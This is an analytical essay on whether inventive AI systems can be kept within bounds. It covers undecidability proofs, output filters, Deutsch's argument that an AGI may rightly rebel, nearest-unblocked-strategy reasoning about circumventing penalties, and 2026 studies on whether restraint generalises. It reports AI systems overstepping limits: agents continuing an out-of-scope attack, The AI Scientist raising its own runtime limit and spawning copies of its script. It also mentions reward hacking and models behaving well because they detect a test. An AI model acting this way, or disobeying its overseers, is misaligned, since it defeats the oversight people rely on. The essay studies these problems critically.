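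The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues itself relies on a form of containment. It must assume that running T does no harm, because otherwise the two-instruction program might be harmful even when T never halts. They justify this assumption by pointing out that T is isolated from the outside world. A program that cannot affect anything is harmless whatever it computes. Alfonseca and colleagues raise two serious objections to total isolation, neither of which involves the halting problem: it gives up the benefits of a superintelligence, and the superintelligence might manipulate people through any channel they leave open.

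### An argument about general intelligence

In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues argue more broadly that any AI capable of general intelligence "will inherently explore behaviours outside predictable constraints", so nobody can guarantee its alignment with human values. Their argument is close to a mathematical version of the inseparability claim. The paper's final version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), appeared in *PNAS Nexus*.

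Their first argument uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent formal system that can express enough arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. They argue that a general AI will run into such statements and have to fall back on rules of thumb or outside data, with unpredictable results. Any second system that people add to constrain the first will be incomplete too, and so will a third. They accept that a weaker system can be predictable. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is an example, but they consider it too limited for general intelligence.

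This argument is weak because being unable to prove a statement doesn't force anyone to misbehave. An accountant who can't settle a question in number theory can still never steal. The system that enforces a bound also doesn't have to be as expressive as the one it constrains. A spending limit needs only addition and a comparison of two totals, which Presburger arithmetic can handle. The argument is stronger as a claim about thoughts, where it resembles the physicist David Deutsch's remark that nobody can prove what a thinking program will never think.

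The second argument comes from the halting problem. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues imagine an agent that simulates a program. The agent's outputs settle to a constant value if the program halts and keep changing if it doesn't. No general method can decide whether such an agent will settle. But settling is not the same as being aligned. An agent that forever alternates between "good morning" and "good evening" never settles but does no harm, and an agent can also settle on a harmful answer.

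They also conclude that the same proof makes steering an AI impossible. If that were right, it would count against their own remedy, which relies on agents steering one another.

### An experiment with provocateurs

That remedy is to build a varied population of agents that keep each other in check, instead of looking for one perfectly aligned system. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues call this "agentic neurodivergence". One agent might try to bring about the best outcomes, another to follow moral rules, another to find the truth and another to explore new ideas. The researchers hope that if one agent becomes dangerous, the others will oppose it.

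To test the idea, the researchers had language models debate ten ethical questions, such as whether to ban factory farming and how to stop the exploitation of nature "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". In some runs, they assigned the models roles, including a "Conservation Advocate" that put ecology above everything else, a "Human Advocate" that tried to minimise harm to people, and an "Unconstrained Problem Solver" whose only priority was efficiency. Provocateurs then tried to change the models' opinions. Each debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row, and the experiment produced 1,029 comments.

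The main measure was an opinion stability index, weighted 40 per cent on how well a comment's meaning fits the recent discussion, 30 per cent on changes in the text's complexity and 30 per cent on changes in emotional tone. A fall below a threshold counts as a change of opinion. The change is attributed to a provocateur if the comment also resembles what the provocateur has just written, or if the change follows shifts in the provocateur's own comments.

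| | Commercial models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters include | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok-2, LLaMA, Mistral | Qwen, Dolphin-Phi, OpenChat, DeepSeek-Coder |
| Provocateurs | One human expert in AI ethics | Two models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama |
| Largest number of distinct clusters of opinion | 5 | More than 12 |
| Change in meaning between comments (0 is none) | Mostly below 0.4 | Up to 1.0 |
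| Most easily influenced | LLaMA | OpenChat |

The commercial models mostly kept to cautious, human-centred positions, while the open ones shifted position much more. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute the difference to the guardrails that companies build into their models. They may be right, but the comparison can't establish it. As they acknowledge, the open group faced two provocateurs and the commercial group only one. The provocateurs were also of different kinds. The analysis covered all comments, so the provocateurs' own comments presumably added to the clusters. The "commercial" label is also loose, because Meta publishes the weights of its LLaMA models for anyone to download.

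The index is also a rough guide to opinion, because a model can score as less stable when it switches from a long, cheerful answer to a short, curt one, even if it defends the same position in both.

King's College London's summary of the work, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), adds that the commercial models' rigidity made them harder to correct if they were already off course. The debates did not test this, because the provocateurs challenged models that started from ordinary positions, not harmful ones. It is reasonable to suspect that a model that resists bad arguments will also resist good ones, but good training might teach it to tell them apart.

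### Would a varied population be safer?

The experiment measured how varied the opinions were, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues treat variety as a sign of resilience. Resilience would mean that when one agent starts to do harm, the others stop it, but the researchers report no such case. If anything, their results suggest the opposite, because Qwen and Dolphin-Phi often agreed with the provocateurs, and agents that are easy to influence can spread a bad idea as well as resist it.

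The preprint also argues that if agents have unrelated objectives, the chance that all of them turn harmful together falls exponentially as their number grows. For example, if each of five independent agents has a 10 per cent chance of turning harmful, the chance that all five do is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But the chance that *at least one* does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single agent. More agents are safer only if the good ones can stop a bad one in time, which they can't do if it can wipe a company's records in a second.

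Independence is doubtful too. According to the preprint itself, the models' similar answers may come from shared biases in their training data. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects further evidence that groups can behave worse than their members. He cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethics. He also quotes an agent that took part in the recent attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then gave its peers' participation as one reason to continue.

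None of this refutes the proposal. Großmann points out that no study of this kind first established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, and the agents in the attack may have been too similar to check each other. A proper test would let varied agents act in a shared environment, make one harmful, and compare the damage with that in a uniform population of the same size.

### Building from proven parts

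Melo and colleagues agree that alignment is undecidable and give their own proof. They imagine a verifier that supposedly recognises every aligned program, then construct a program that runs a copy of the verifier on itself and behaves badly if judged aligned, and well if not. No procedure can therefore judge every program after it is written, but they remain hopeful and argue that designers should write only programs whose good behaviour follows from how they are built.

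One approach starts with a small set of parts that provably have some property, and ways of combining them that preserve it. Every program built this way has the property, and there are still infinitely many possible programs. Suppose a programming language has instructions that can read files but none that can delete them. Then no program in that language can delete a file, however ingenious it is, and nobody has to inspect the programs one by one.

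Melo and colleagues are most interested in the property of halting. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always finishes. Its alignment is therefore decidable, because people could in principle try every input, but trying them all isn't feasible. An input of L bits has 2^L possible values. A black-and-white picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 bits, which makes about 10³⁰⁸ different pictures.

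The halting problem returns with agents, because they run a network repeatedly in a loop that might never end. In their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), the same researchers propose a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest allowing only about 32 possible final states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one. The step limit makes the agent somewhat less inventive, since it can't reach ideas that take longer to find. Melo and colleagues also stress that halting lets people check whether a system is aligned but doesn't make it aligned.

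### A filter for chess moves

The most useful design in Melo and colleagues' work is a filter. A second program, which they call the judge, inspects each output before it leaves the system. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a safe one prepared in advance.

Chess makes a good example. Let the generator be any program at all that reads a position and proposes a move. It may be brilliant, broken or malicious. By Rice's theorem, no general method can tell whether such a program will ever propose an illegal move. Now put it behind a filter that works as follows:

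1. List all the legal moves in the current position. If there are none, the game is over.
2. Give the generator 60 seconds to propose a move.
3. If the proposal is on the list, play it.
4. If it is not on the list, or if time runs out, play the first move on the list.

White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, sixteen with pawns and four with knights. If the generator proposes jumping a rook over its own pawn, which is not one of the 20, the filter plays the first legal move instead. It lets a legal knight move through.

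The whole system always plays legally because every move it plays comes from step 3 or step 4, and both steps play only moves on the list. This proof doesn't depend on how the generator works, so it holds for every generator. The time limit is essential because without it, the filter would wait forever for a generator that never returned an output.

This design loses very little novelty. The filter doesn't test for familiarity, so a move as surprising as Move 37 in Go would pass as easily as an ordinary opening. The system loses only the ideas that take more than 60 seconds, and it plays a poor move whenever it falls back on the list. The proof assumes that the generator has no channel to the outside world except the moves it proposes.

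### From "legal" to "harmless"

The chess filter works because a computer can list the legal moves in an instant. A slightly stricter filter, which allowed only moves that don't throw away a win, would be impractical. Chess is finite, so a computer could in principle check each move by searching every continuation, but there are far too many to search.

A filter for harmless outputs has a worse problem, because there is no agreed test to program into it. Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main difficulty of their method. Großmann explains that this is hard because people disagree about values, their values change, and the harm a thing does can depend on facts nobody knows yet. He imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction for a treatment. The work looks harmless at the time, but a new pathogen later appears that relies on a closely related interaction,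 and the same knowledge could then help somebody make it more dangerous.

Designers can use a substitute for harm that a computer can check, such as whether a proposed molecule resembles a known poison, but a poison unlike any known one would pass. They could instead allow only molecules that resemble ones already known to be safe, but this would block most real discoveries. Designers of the chess filter don't face this tradeoff, because a move's legality has nothing to do with its novelty. People often rely on familiarity as evidence of safety, so a stricter harm filter tends to remove more of what is new.

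If the generator writes programs, Rice's theorem also applies to the filter's task. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file. The filter can still accept only programs written in a language without a delete instruction, or only programs that come with a proof that they never delete a file, but it will reject some good programs.

Narrower bounds are easier to enforce. A computer can check rules such as "spend no more than £100" and "send nothing outside this network", provided that all payments and messages pass through the filter, although neither rule refers directly to harm. Working systems that pair a generator with a checker rely on tests of this kind.

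Großmann argues that alignment is unsolvable even where people can agree on a target. He cites results showing that some verification problems are very hard even for systems that always halt. For instance, checking simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. He adds that these are worst-case results and do not imply that every restricted system or every property is hard to verify. The chess filter, for example, is easy to verify.

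He argues that the focus on worst cases is justified because people are asking for general guarantees and because rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about 100 times a day if it handles 100 million requests daily. Testing can make such failures rarer, but a proof like the one for the chess filter rules them out, no matter how many games the system plays.

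## Does the thinking that invents also break rules?

The mathematical results do not settle whether an inventive system will tend to break its bounds. Researchers have offered two arguments that it will, both based on how invention works. The physicist David Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), argues that a creative mind must be free to reject the goals people give it. Some AI safety researchers argue that even a system that keeps its goal will invent ways around the rules.

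### A mind that can disobey

Deutsch is writing about AGI. He starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's account of knowledge, in which people learn by guessing explanations and then criticising their guesses. His argument has five steps:

1. Thinking means creating explanations by guessing and criticising.
2. This search has no fixed objective. Thinkers invent their objectives along the way and keep revising them, as they do with other ideas.
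3. A thinker must therefore be free to consider any idea and to decide by its own standards which ones to pursue.
4. One of those ideas is to refuse what other people want.
5. Designers who remove the ability to disobey therefore remove the ability to create.

He illustrates this with chess. A chess engine searches for moves that lead to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. Since Turing's first design in 1948, programmers have improved such engines by limiting the search to the most promising lines of play. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide halfway through a game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one. It could invent a new game or refuse to play. A chess engine can't consider these options because its designers excluded them, and it plays well because they did.

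Deutsch also thinks it would be wrong to constrain an AGI in this way. He regards an AGI as a person, so to him, building one that could not help playing chess would be like raising a child who cannot choose his own path in life. He thinks such an AGI would have a right to rebel, and that some eventually would.

He is much less worried about AGIs that live as free members of an open society, since he sees no reason they would be more violent than people. Some would commit crimes, and courts could fine them, which would reduce their access to computer hardware. An AGI that copied itself to escape punishment would be like a gang boss who sends others to commit his crimes, and the law already has ways to deal with gang bosses.

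So Deutsch holds the weak form of the inseparability claim for every AGI, because each *could* break its bounds. He holds something like the strong form only for AGIs that people enslave.

### Creative people who keep rules

The weakest step in the argument is from revising objectives to being ready to drop any of them. A pharmacologist may abandon one theory after another, and even drop the disease she set out to cure for a more promising problem, yet never test a drug on patients without their consent. She could reconsider that rule, and perhaps she has, but she keeps it because she agrees with it. Deutsch himself insists that people mostly keep promises and obey the law for moral reasons, not from fear of punishment.

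The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized a more general reply, the orthogonality thesis. It is the idea that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. A brilliant engineer, for example, could use her knowledge of steel to build hospitals or to make paper clips. If the thesis is correct, a highly inventive machine could have the lasting goal of working within the limits people set.

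The thesis doesn't refute Deutsch by itself, because he rejects its assumption that a goal is separate from the search for ways to reach it. He thinks a creative mind searches for goals as well. The thesis isn't very reassuring either, since it allows for an inventive machine with a terrible goal. But to answer it, Deutsch would need to explain why a mind that revises its ideas could not hold on to one of them.

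Deutsch's explanation is that forcing creativity into a single channel damages it, and his evidence is historical. For hundreds of thousands of years, people had the mental capacity to innovate but made almost no progress. He thinks their cultures trained children so relentlessly to conform that they grew up dreading anything new. This is a conjecture about societies that left no written records. Even if he is right, those cultures suppressed novelty itself, which would reduce invention much more than forbidding a few kinds of harm, such as theft.

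### Free to think, free to act

Deutsch's third step is about which ideas a mind may consider, not which actions it may take. A crime novelist can imagine a murder without committing one. Similarly, an AGI could be free to consider any plan and still need a person's approval before spending money. The fines Deutsch suggests also limit an AGI's actions but not its thoughts.

This distinction is a better defense of outside barriers than of training. An outside barrier can restrict what a system does while leaving it free to think about anything, but training can make some thoughts less likely to occur. Deutsch objects specifically to closing off parts of the space of ideas, so his objection is strongest against that kind of training.

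He could reply that people rarely invent by thought alone. They build things and see what happens, so a limit on action also limits their ability to criticise their guesses. That is true, but the damage depends on the limit. A chemist who must wait a month for permission to run a dangerous experiment is delayed, but she can still come up with new ideas.

The moral objection is harder to answer. A prisoner's thoughts are free too, but imprisoning an innocent person is still wrong. If an AGI were a person, the people confining it would need a better justification than the usefulness of its inventions.

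### Is anything creative in Deutsch's sense?

AlphaGo produced surprising and valuable moves while pursuing a fixed objective, so it looks like a counterexample. Deutsch can reply that AlphaGo is not creative in his sense because it does not create explanations. In 2019 he thought this was true of every existing AI. He saw nothing wrong with narrowing such systems further, because they were not people and it did them no harm.

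Deutsch has since put more weight on motives. He describes human thinking as mainly choosing motivations rather than turning given motivations into actions, according to The Decoder's article *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

This reply saves the argument but makes it less interesting. If "creative" partly means choosing one's own goals, then a creative system can obviously reject other people's. People who want new medicines or theories need to know whether a system without that freedom can still invent them. Systems with fixed objectives have already made mathematical discoveries, though Deutsch could answer that a proof is not a new explanation of how the world works.

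A test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, comes closer to settling the matter. Suppose a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum physics, and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. According to The Decoder, Deutsch accepts that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. Suppose instead that people assigned the problem, and the model solved it and then waited for its next instruction. It would have produced one of the deepest explanations in physics without choosing its own motives, which would be strong evidence against the link Deutsch draws between explaining and disobeying.

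Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion from more practical premises. Nobody can specify a goal so completely that it excludes every harmful way of reaching it, and the world is unpredictable. A useful general agent therefore has to work out its own sub-goals and methods as it goes. Minai lists thirteen attributes that such an agent needs, including autonomy, self-motivation, creativity and lifelong learning, and thinks that even a robot waiter would need all of them. These attributes would also enable the agent to deceive, disobey and do harm. Minai infers that designers must trade them off against obedience and honesty, and should aim only for "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that almost everyone affected finds acceptable almost all the time.

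Most of this argument concerns what an agent is able to do. But Minai also points out that an agent that keeps learning for years might lose the good habits its makers gave it, either gradually or by choice. This is a better reason to worry, because it concerns what the agent will tend to do.

### The factory scheduler

The argument from AI safety researchers does not need an agent that chooses its own goals. Imagine a program that schedules work in a factory and learns to make as much profit as possible. A rush order comes in. The manager doesn't want exhausted workers, so in training she subtracts £5,000 from the score of any plan with a shift longer than eight hours. The most profitable plans are as follows:

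| Plan | Profit | Score with penalty | Exhausts workers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend every shift from eight hours to twelve | £10,000 | £5,000 | Yes |
| Give the same workers a four-hour shift straight after their eight-hour one | £9,900 | £9,900 | Yes |
| Run the production line 50 per cent faster for eight hours | £9,500 | £9,500 | Yes |
| Split the order into batches and run each with similar jobs, to save time changing tools | £9,000 | £9,000 | No |
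| Hire temporary workers | £8,000 | £8,000 | No |

The manager's penalty stops the scheduler from extending shifts, so it gives the same people a second shift instead, which is effectively overtime. The scheduler is searching for the highest-scoring plan, not trying to defy her, and the penalty doesn't cover second shifts.

The double shift comes from the useful habit of splitting any task that is too big for one slot. The same habit produces the batch plan, an improvement the manager would welcome. If she trained the scheduler never to split tasks, she would prevent the double shift but also lose the batch plan.

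The general argument, which might be called the recombination argument, runs like this:

1. Some forbidden plans really would help a system reach its goal.
2. A good problem-solver finds helpful plans by combining general habits, such as splitting up a task, substituting one resource for another, or restating a problem in simpler terms.
3. Each habit is useful and harmless in itself.
4. Training against forbidden plans teaches the system to avoid the versions its trainers recognise, but the plans would still help it.
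5. As the system learns more habits, it can combine them into new plans that bring the same benefit in a form its trainers did not recognise.
6. The trainers could suppress the habits themselves, but then the system would be worse at inventing.

Restating problems is especially hard for trainers to deal with. The scheduler might represent the factory as a network of slots, capacities and costs, because it is good at solving problems in that form. Nothing in the network is labeled "overtime", so a trained aversion to overtime may never take effect. The trainers can't just forbid the scheduler to use networks, because it needs them for its ordinary work.

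People who make this argument often use deception as their example, because misleading a supervisor can help with almost any goal she might interfere with. They think the same problem arises with any forbidden plan that would help the system. They also warn that a system with few habits to combine may seem reliably honest after simple training but become less honest as it grows more capable.

The recombination argument supports the strong form of the inseparability claim only under two conditions. The forbidden plan must serve the system's goal, and the system's restraint must be limited to avoiding violations that its trainers recognised.

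### Moving to the next best plan

Yudkowsky's name for the scheduler's double shift would be the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how it arises when people try to fix a system's goal with penalties. Let U(x) be the value the system assigns to a plan x, and P(x) the penalty that people add. The system picks the plan with the highest

U(x) − P(x)

If people penalise an AI system's highest-scoring plan, the next best plan is often a close variant, because whatever made the first plan score well tends to make similar plans score well.

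The entry describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make people happy. The AI plans to give them heroin, and when its programmers penalise that, it switches to cocaine. When they penalise forcing any drug on people, it considers paying humans to do it instead. Later it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. Each fix seems to work until the AI becomes capable enough to think of the next plan.

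Arbital lists three conditions for this problem. The system must choose plans for their results, or search in some similar way. There must be so many possible plans that people cannot be sure they have identified every plan similar to a bad one. People must also be unable to define exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses has too few squares for the problem to arise, since no other square is a close substitute for the centre. Chess has plenty of possible plans, but a program can recognise checkmate exactly, so nobody has to keep correcting the definition of winning.

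People sometimes do the same. When a government bans a profitable practice, businesses often switch to one that barely complies if they expect no penalty for ignoring the spirit of the law.

If the factory manager raised the penalty from £5,000 to £50,000, the scheduler would still choose the double shift. To get the batch plan, she has to extend the penalty to every exhausting plan that scores more than £9,000. The table contains three of them, but a real factory might have hundreds, and a better scheduler would keep finding more.

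Arbital recommends listing the strategies a system may use instead of those it may not. The manager could allow only ordinary shifts and temporary workers. This would protect her staff, but the factory would make £8,000 instead of £9,000 because nobody had thought to list the batch plan. A list of permitted strategies excludes good ideas that nobody foresaw along with the bad ones. A limit on how tired the workers get would rule out all three exhausting plans and still permit the batch plan, provided the manager could measure tiredness reliably.

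A commenter on the entry agrees that penalties of this kind are hopeless, but doubts that sensible designers will rely on them. The commenter sees the problem as a reason to avoid building systems that maximise an explicit goal with a few exceptions, rather than as a forecast of how advanced AI will behave. The entry's author replies that the alternatives will probably turn out to maximise something too, once somebody works out their details.

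### Can a system want to keep the rule?

Supporters of the recombination argument accept that there are ways to avoid the problem. One is to change the situation so that the forbidden plan no longer helps. Suppose the factory had to pay for every injury and faulty part caused by tiredness, and this made all three exhausting plans less profitable than the batch plan. Even if an unrestricted search turned up disguised overtime, the scheduler would have no reason to use it. This solution doesn't reduce novelty, but for a general agent it would have to work for every goal in every situation.

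The other solution is to ensure the system never combines its habits into a forbidden plan. Its designers would need to know in detail which habits it has and how they interact. They might restrict the subjects it can think about and have experts review every new combination that makes a goal look much easier to reach. The most inventive systems would need the most review, so this would slow invention where it is most valuable.

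Critics think the argument overlooks a better option, a system that has the rule as one of its own goals. The scheduler's only goal in the example is profit, so the rule is an obstacle. If keeping the workers rested were also a goal, the scheduler would use its inventiveness to protect their rest. It would look for disguised overtime in its own plans and count finding any as a success.

A little mathematics shows that such a system is possible. Let A be the hours a worker spends on production and B the hours of rest, and suppose the scheduler tries to maximise

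log A + log B

This is the same as maximising A × B. If a scheduler divides 12 hours between work and rest and multiplies the two, 11 hours of work and 1 of rest give 11, 8 and 4 give 32, and 6 and 6 give 36. The scheduler does best by balancing them. It would have no reason to drop rest from its goal, because its schedules would then be worse by its current goal. Two competing goals can therefore be stable, although the formula doesn't guarantee that training would produce them.

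Defenders of the argument reply that rest would be much harder to teach than profit. Profit is a single, concrete result, whereas "don't exhaust anyone" or "don't deceive anyone" covers a huge range of cases, and mistakes about unusual ones could be serious. If the manager measured rest from timesheets, the scheduler might learn to improve the timesheets rather than let people rest. The critics admit that nobody knows how to reliably teach a system the right goal, so the dispute is largely about how difficult that would be.

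Another suggestion is to have the system treat looking for a workaround as a violation. Business partners who sincerely reject a practice will not pay a contractor to do it for them, because they can see that this would also break their rule. Similarly, the scheduler could translate each plan from its network back into ordinary terms and check whether it amounts to overtime. But this check must be as clever as the rest of the system and improve along with it, and building it may be about as hard as making the rule one of the system's own goals.

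These objections weaken step 6 the most. A system that understands and cares about the purpose of a rule can keep all its useful habits. Step 4 is still a good reason to distrust rules that a system has learned only from examples of what not to do.

### Does restraint carry over to new situations?

If training teaches an AI system only to avoid familiar violations, its restraint should fail in unfamiliar situations. Several experiments from 2026 offer mixed evidence on this.

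Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks that an agent could complete within stated limits, though it would earn more by breaking them. In one task, the agent could send work to an outside computing service up to a fixed allowance, but could get more done by exceeding it. The limit applied to the agent's total use across all accounts, so the agent could not avoid it by spreading requests between them. The factory manager could block the double shift in the same way, by limiting each worker's hours per day instead of the length of each shift.

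When Shen rewarded a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, only for completed work, it learned to break the limits, including on some tasks where it had shown no violations before training. Violations spread even when they raised the reward in only a quarter of the training tasks. After 128 training updates, the model increased its reward by breaking the limits in 97.9 per cent of attempts at a task with a limited service.

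Shen then subtracted 1 from the reward whenever the record of an attempt showed any violation. In theory, a penalty λ makes compliance the best strategy if

λ > V_s − V_c

where V_s is the value of the best plan that breaks a limit and V_c is the value of the best plan that doesn't. In the factory, the difference is £10,000 − £9,000 = £1,000, so a £5,000 penalty is easily large enough if it catches every exhausting plan.

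After training a model with this penalty on limited resources, Shen tested it on 32 new tasks of a different kind, in which the evidence and approvals it needed could change during the work. It finished without a violation 89.1 per cent of the time, compared with 53.1 per cent for a model trained on completed work alone. Both models did all the required work, so the extra restraint did not reduce output. The model also adapted its behaviour when it had wider permissions, so it was not simply being overcautious.

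This is good evidence that a penalty can teach a model more than just to avoid particular violations. It is weaker evidence against the recombination argument, which concerns plans that trainers fail to recognise. Shen designed the tasks so that a program could detect every violation, and the instructions always stated the limits. A small model also has fewer habits to combine than a large one, so the same training might work less well on a more inventive system.

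*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader kind of training tried at OpenAI. The researchers generated realistic conversations that tested fifteen traits, such as honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and used them for 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning. They compared this model with one that had the same amount of training on ordinary data only. On 53 evaluations that other people had built or that OpenAI already used, the model trained on the conversations did better on 44, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on 3.

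In a stricter experiment, the special conversations were all about health. The resulting model still did better on a test of reward hacking in impossible programming tasks, scoring 0.400 against 0.136 (higher is better). Conversations about health are unlikely to teach a model which programming tricks to avoid, so it probably learned something more general than a list of forbidden acts. Its score still leaves a lot of room for reward hacking.

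Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether good conduct survives later training, which bears on Minai's worry about agents that keep learning. They trained models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model that had earlier been trained in good traits lost less of its good behaviour than an ordinary model, although the researchers cannot yet say exactly why.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a company testing its own method, partly with its own evaluations. In any behavioural test, a capable model may also detect that it is being tested and behave well for that reason, which could raise its score without making it more trustworthy in ordinary use.

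Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that the safe way to do a task depends on its details in a more complicated way than the quickest way does. This is a reason to expect restraint to carry over to new tasks less well than ability.

Suppose a drone delivers parcels on the far side of a tower. If the destination moves one metre to the right, the direct route barely changes, but the safest route may switch from the left of the tower to the right, a difference of perhaps 40 metres. If a learner trained on both routes averages them for a destination in between, it will steer the drone into the tower.

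The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity. It is the largest ratio between a change in the right answer and the change in the task that caused it. In the example, the ratio is at least 40 for the safe route and much smaller for the direct one. A higher constant generally makes it harder to learn the right answers for new tasks from a limited set of examples. Slutzky and colleagues study a simple class of control problems in which safety means performing well despite the worst possible disturbances. They prove that, under certain conditions, requiring safety can make the constant arbitrarily larger.

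They also trained learners to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The learners controlled a simulated linear system, flew a simulated quadcopter, or did customer-management work as language-model agents. The learners copied both kinds of teacher about equally well on tasks from training, but were considerably worse at copying the safe one on new tasks.

This result is also limited because Slutzky and colleagues measure how closely the learner matches its teacher, and a learner can depart from a safe teacher without doing anything dangerous. Their learners also copied demonstrations, while Shen's model tried its own strategies and lost reward when it broke a limit. That difference may help explain why restraint carried over better in Shen's experiments.

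If Slutzky and colleagues are right, though, the problem is worst for inventive systems. Inventing usually takes a system away from its training examples, where its ability would hold up better than its restraint.

None of these experiments measured inventiveness, so they do not test the recombination argument directly. Researchers could test it by training a series of increasingly capable schedulers on the same examples of overtime. They would then count how often each one finds a disguised form of overtime and how often it finds a real improvement like the batch plan. If both counts rise with capability, the recombination argument is probably right about that kind of training. If only the improvements increase, the schedulers have learned what the rule is for.

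## What have inventive systems done outside their bounds?

Inventive systems have been crossing their designers' bounds since at least the 1990s, at first in simulations and more recently on other people's computers. Some early systems broke rules that experimenters had assumed but not stated, while some agents in 2026 exceeded limits stated in their instructions.

### Bounds nobody stated

The oldest cases come from digital evolution, in which a program makes random changes to candidate designs, scores the results and breeds from the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who ran such experiments.

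In 1994 Karl Sims, who also wrote the image-breeding program that Boden discusses, evolved simulated creatures with bodies of jointed blocks. He wanted them to learn to walk, so he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some turned somersaults as they fell to travel further. Sims therefore had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed. In other experiments, creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that errors built up in the simulated physics and pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. After he repaired such faults, the same search produced many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

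Two robot experiments allow a closer comparison because both used the same algorithm, MAP-Elites. It divides the possible designs into cells by chosen features and keeps the best design it finds for each cell. One team used it to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. They sorted its gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, so that a robot with a broken leg could quickly find a gait that still worked. They assumed that the cell for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground would stay empty, but the search found a gait for it in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows.

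Another team used the search algorithm MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. They then disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box clumsily. The algorithm found a way to hit the box so that the box forced the fingers apart and lodged between them, which let the arm carry it again.

The elbow walk was a welcome discovery, while the forced grip defeated the purpose of the experiment. The algorithm worked the same way in both cases, finding a movement that people had thought impossible, and an engineer with a broken robot arm could have used the forced grip. The experimenters judged the two results differently because of what they wanted, which they had not included in the score.

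*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel with 26 stories from other branches of AI, agrees that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits. In one story, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a controller for a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the reactor's physicists had thought impossible. But it did this with coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team never to use that strategy again because it might break something.

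The researchers retrained the controller without access to those coils, and it still controlled the plasma, so they lost little or nothing they wanted by adding the new bound. But they only thought of it after the reactor had been strained, and a weaker machine might have broken first.

These stories cannot show how often such things happen, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions, and people don't submit stories about searches that behaved as expected. The stories are good evidence that an unstated bound does not stop a search that gains by crossing it. They are weaker evidence about whether an inventive system can keep to a bound it has been given.

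### A limit on running time

In 2024 the company Sakana AI and its university partners introduced The AI Scientist, a system built on language models that does machine-learning research. It proposes an idea, writes and runs code to test it, and describes the results in a paper. It produced hundreds of papers in about a week.

The developers of the AI Scientist allowed two hours for each execution of its code. They told Dharna and colleagues that in one case the experiments hit this limit. Instead of making its code faster, the system tried to raise the limit to four hours. In another run, it added an instruction that made its script launch itself, and the script kept starting new copies until it crashed.

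The limit was explicit this time, but the system could change it with its ordinary tools. The AI Scientist edits code to test new ideas and repair failed experiments, and here it could also edit code to give itself more time. The developers found these attempts easy to spot and fix. They worried more about what a cleverer system might try.

The same system had some reasonable research ideas. One of its papers proposed a way to study grokking, in which a neural network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data. Months later, human researchers independently published essentially the same idea, in more depth and with better execution.

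The system that tampered with its timer went on to produce some new and useful work, although it was modest. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) announced that a paper by an improved version had passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose organisers had agreed to the experiment. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal*, reviewers gave it an average score of 6.33, just above the threshold, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned. It was one of three submissions, and *AI Scientist passes workshop review* reports that none of them met the standard of the main conference. Sakana AI reports that *Nature* has since published a paper on the whole project.

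### Raising the score without doing the task

Some bounds are implied by the objective. A teacher who sets an exam wants her pupils to learn the subject, and she doesn't think she needs to tell them not to steal the marking scheme.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, crossed a bound of this kind. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace them with tests. Their system consists of coding agents. Each agent has a language model at its centre, which never changes, and a layer of ordinary code that gives the model tools and organises its work. The agents rewrite this outer layer as follows:

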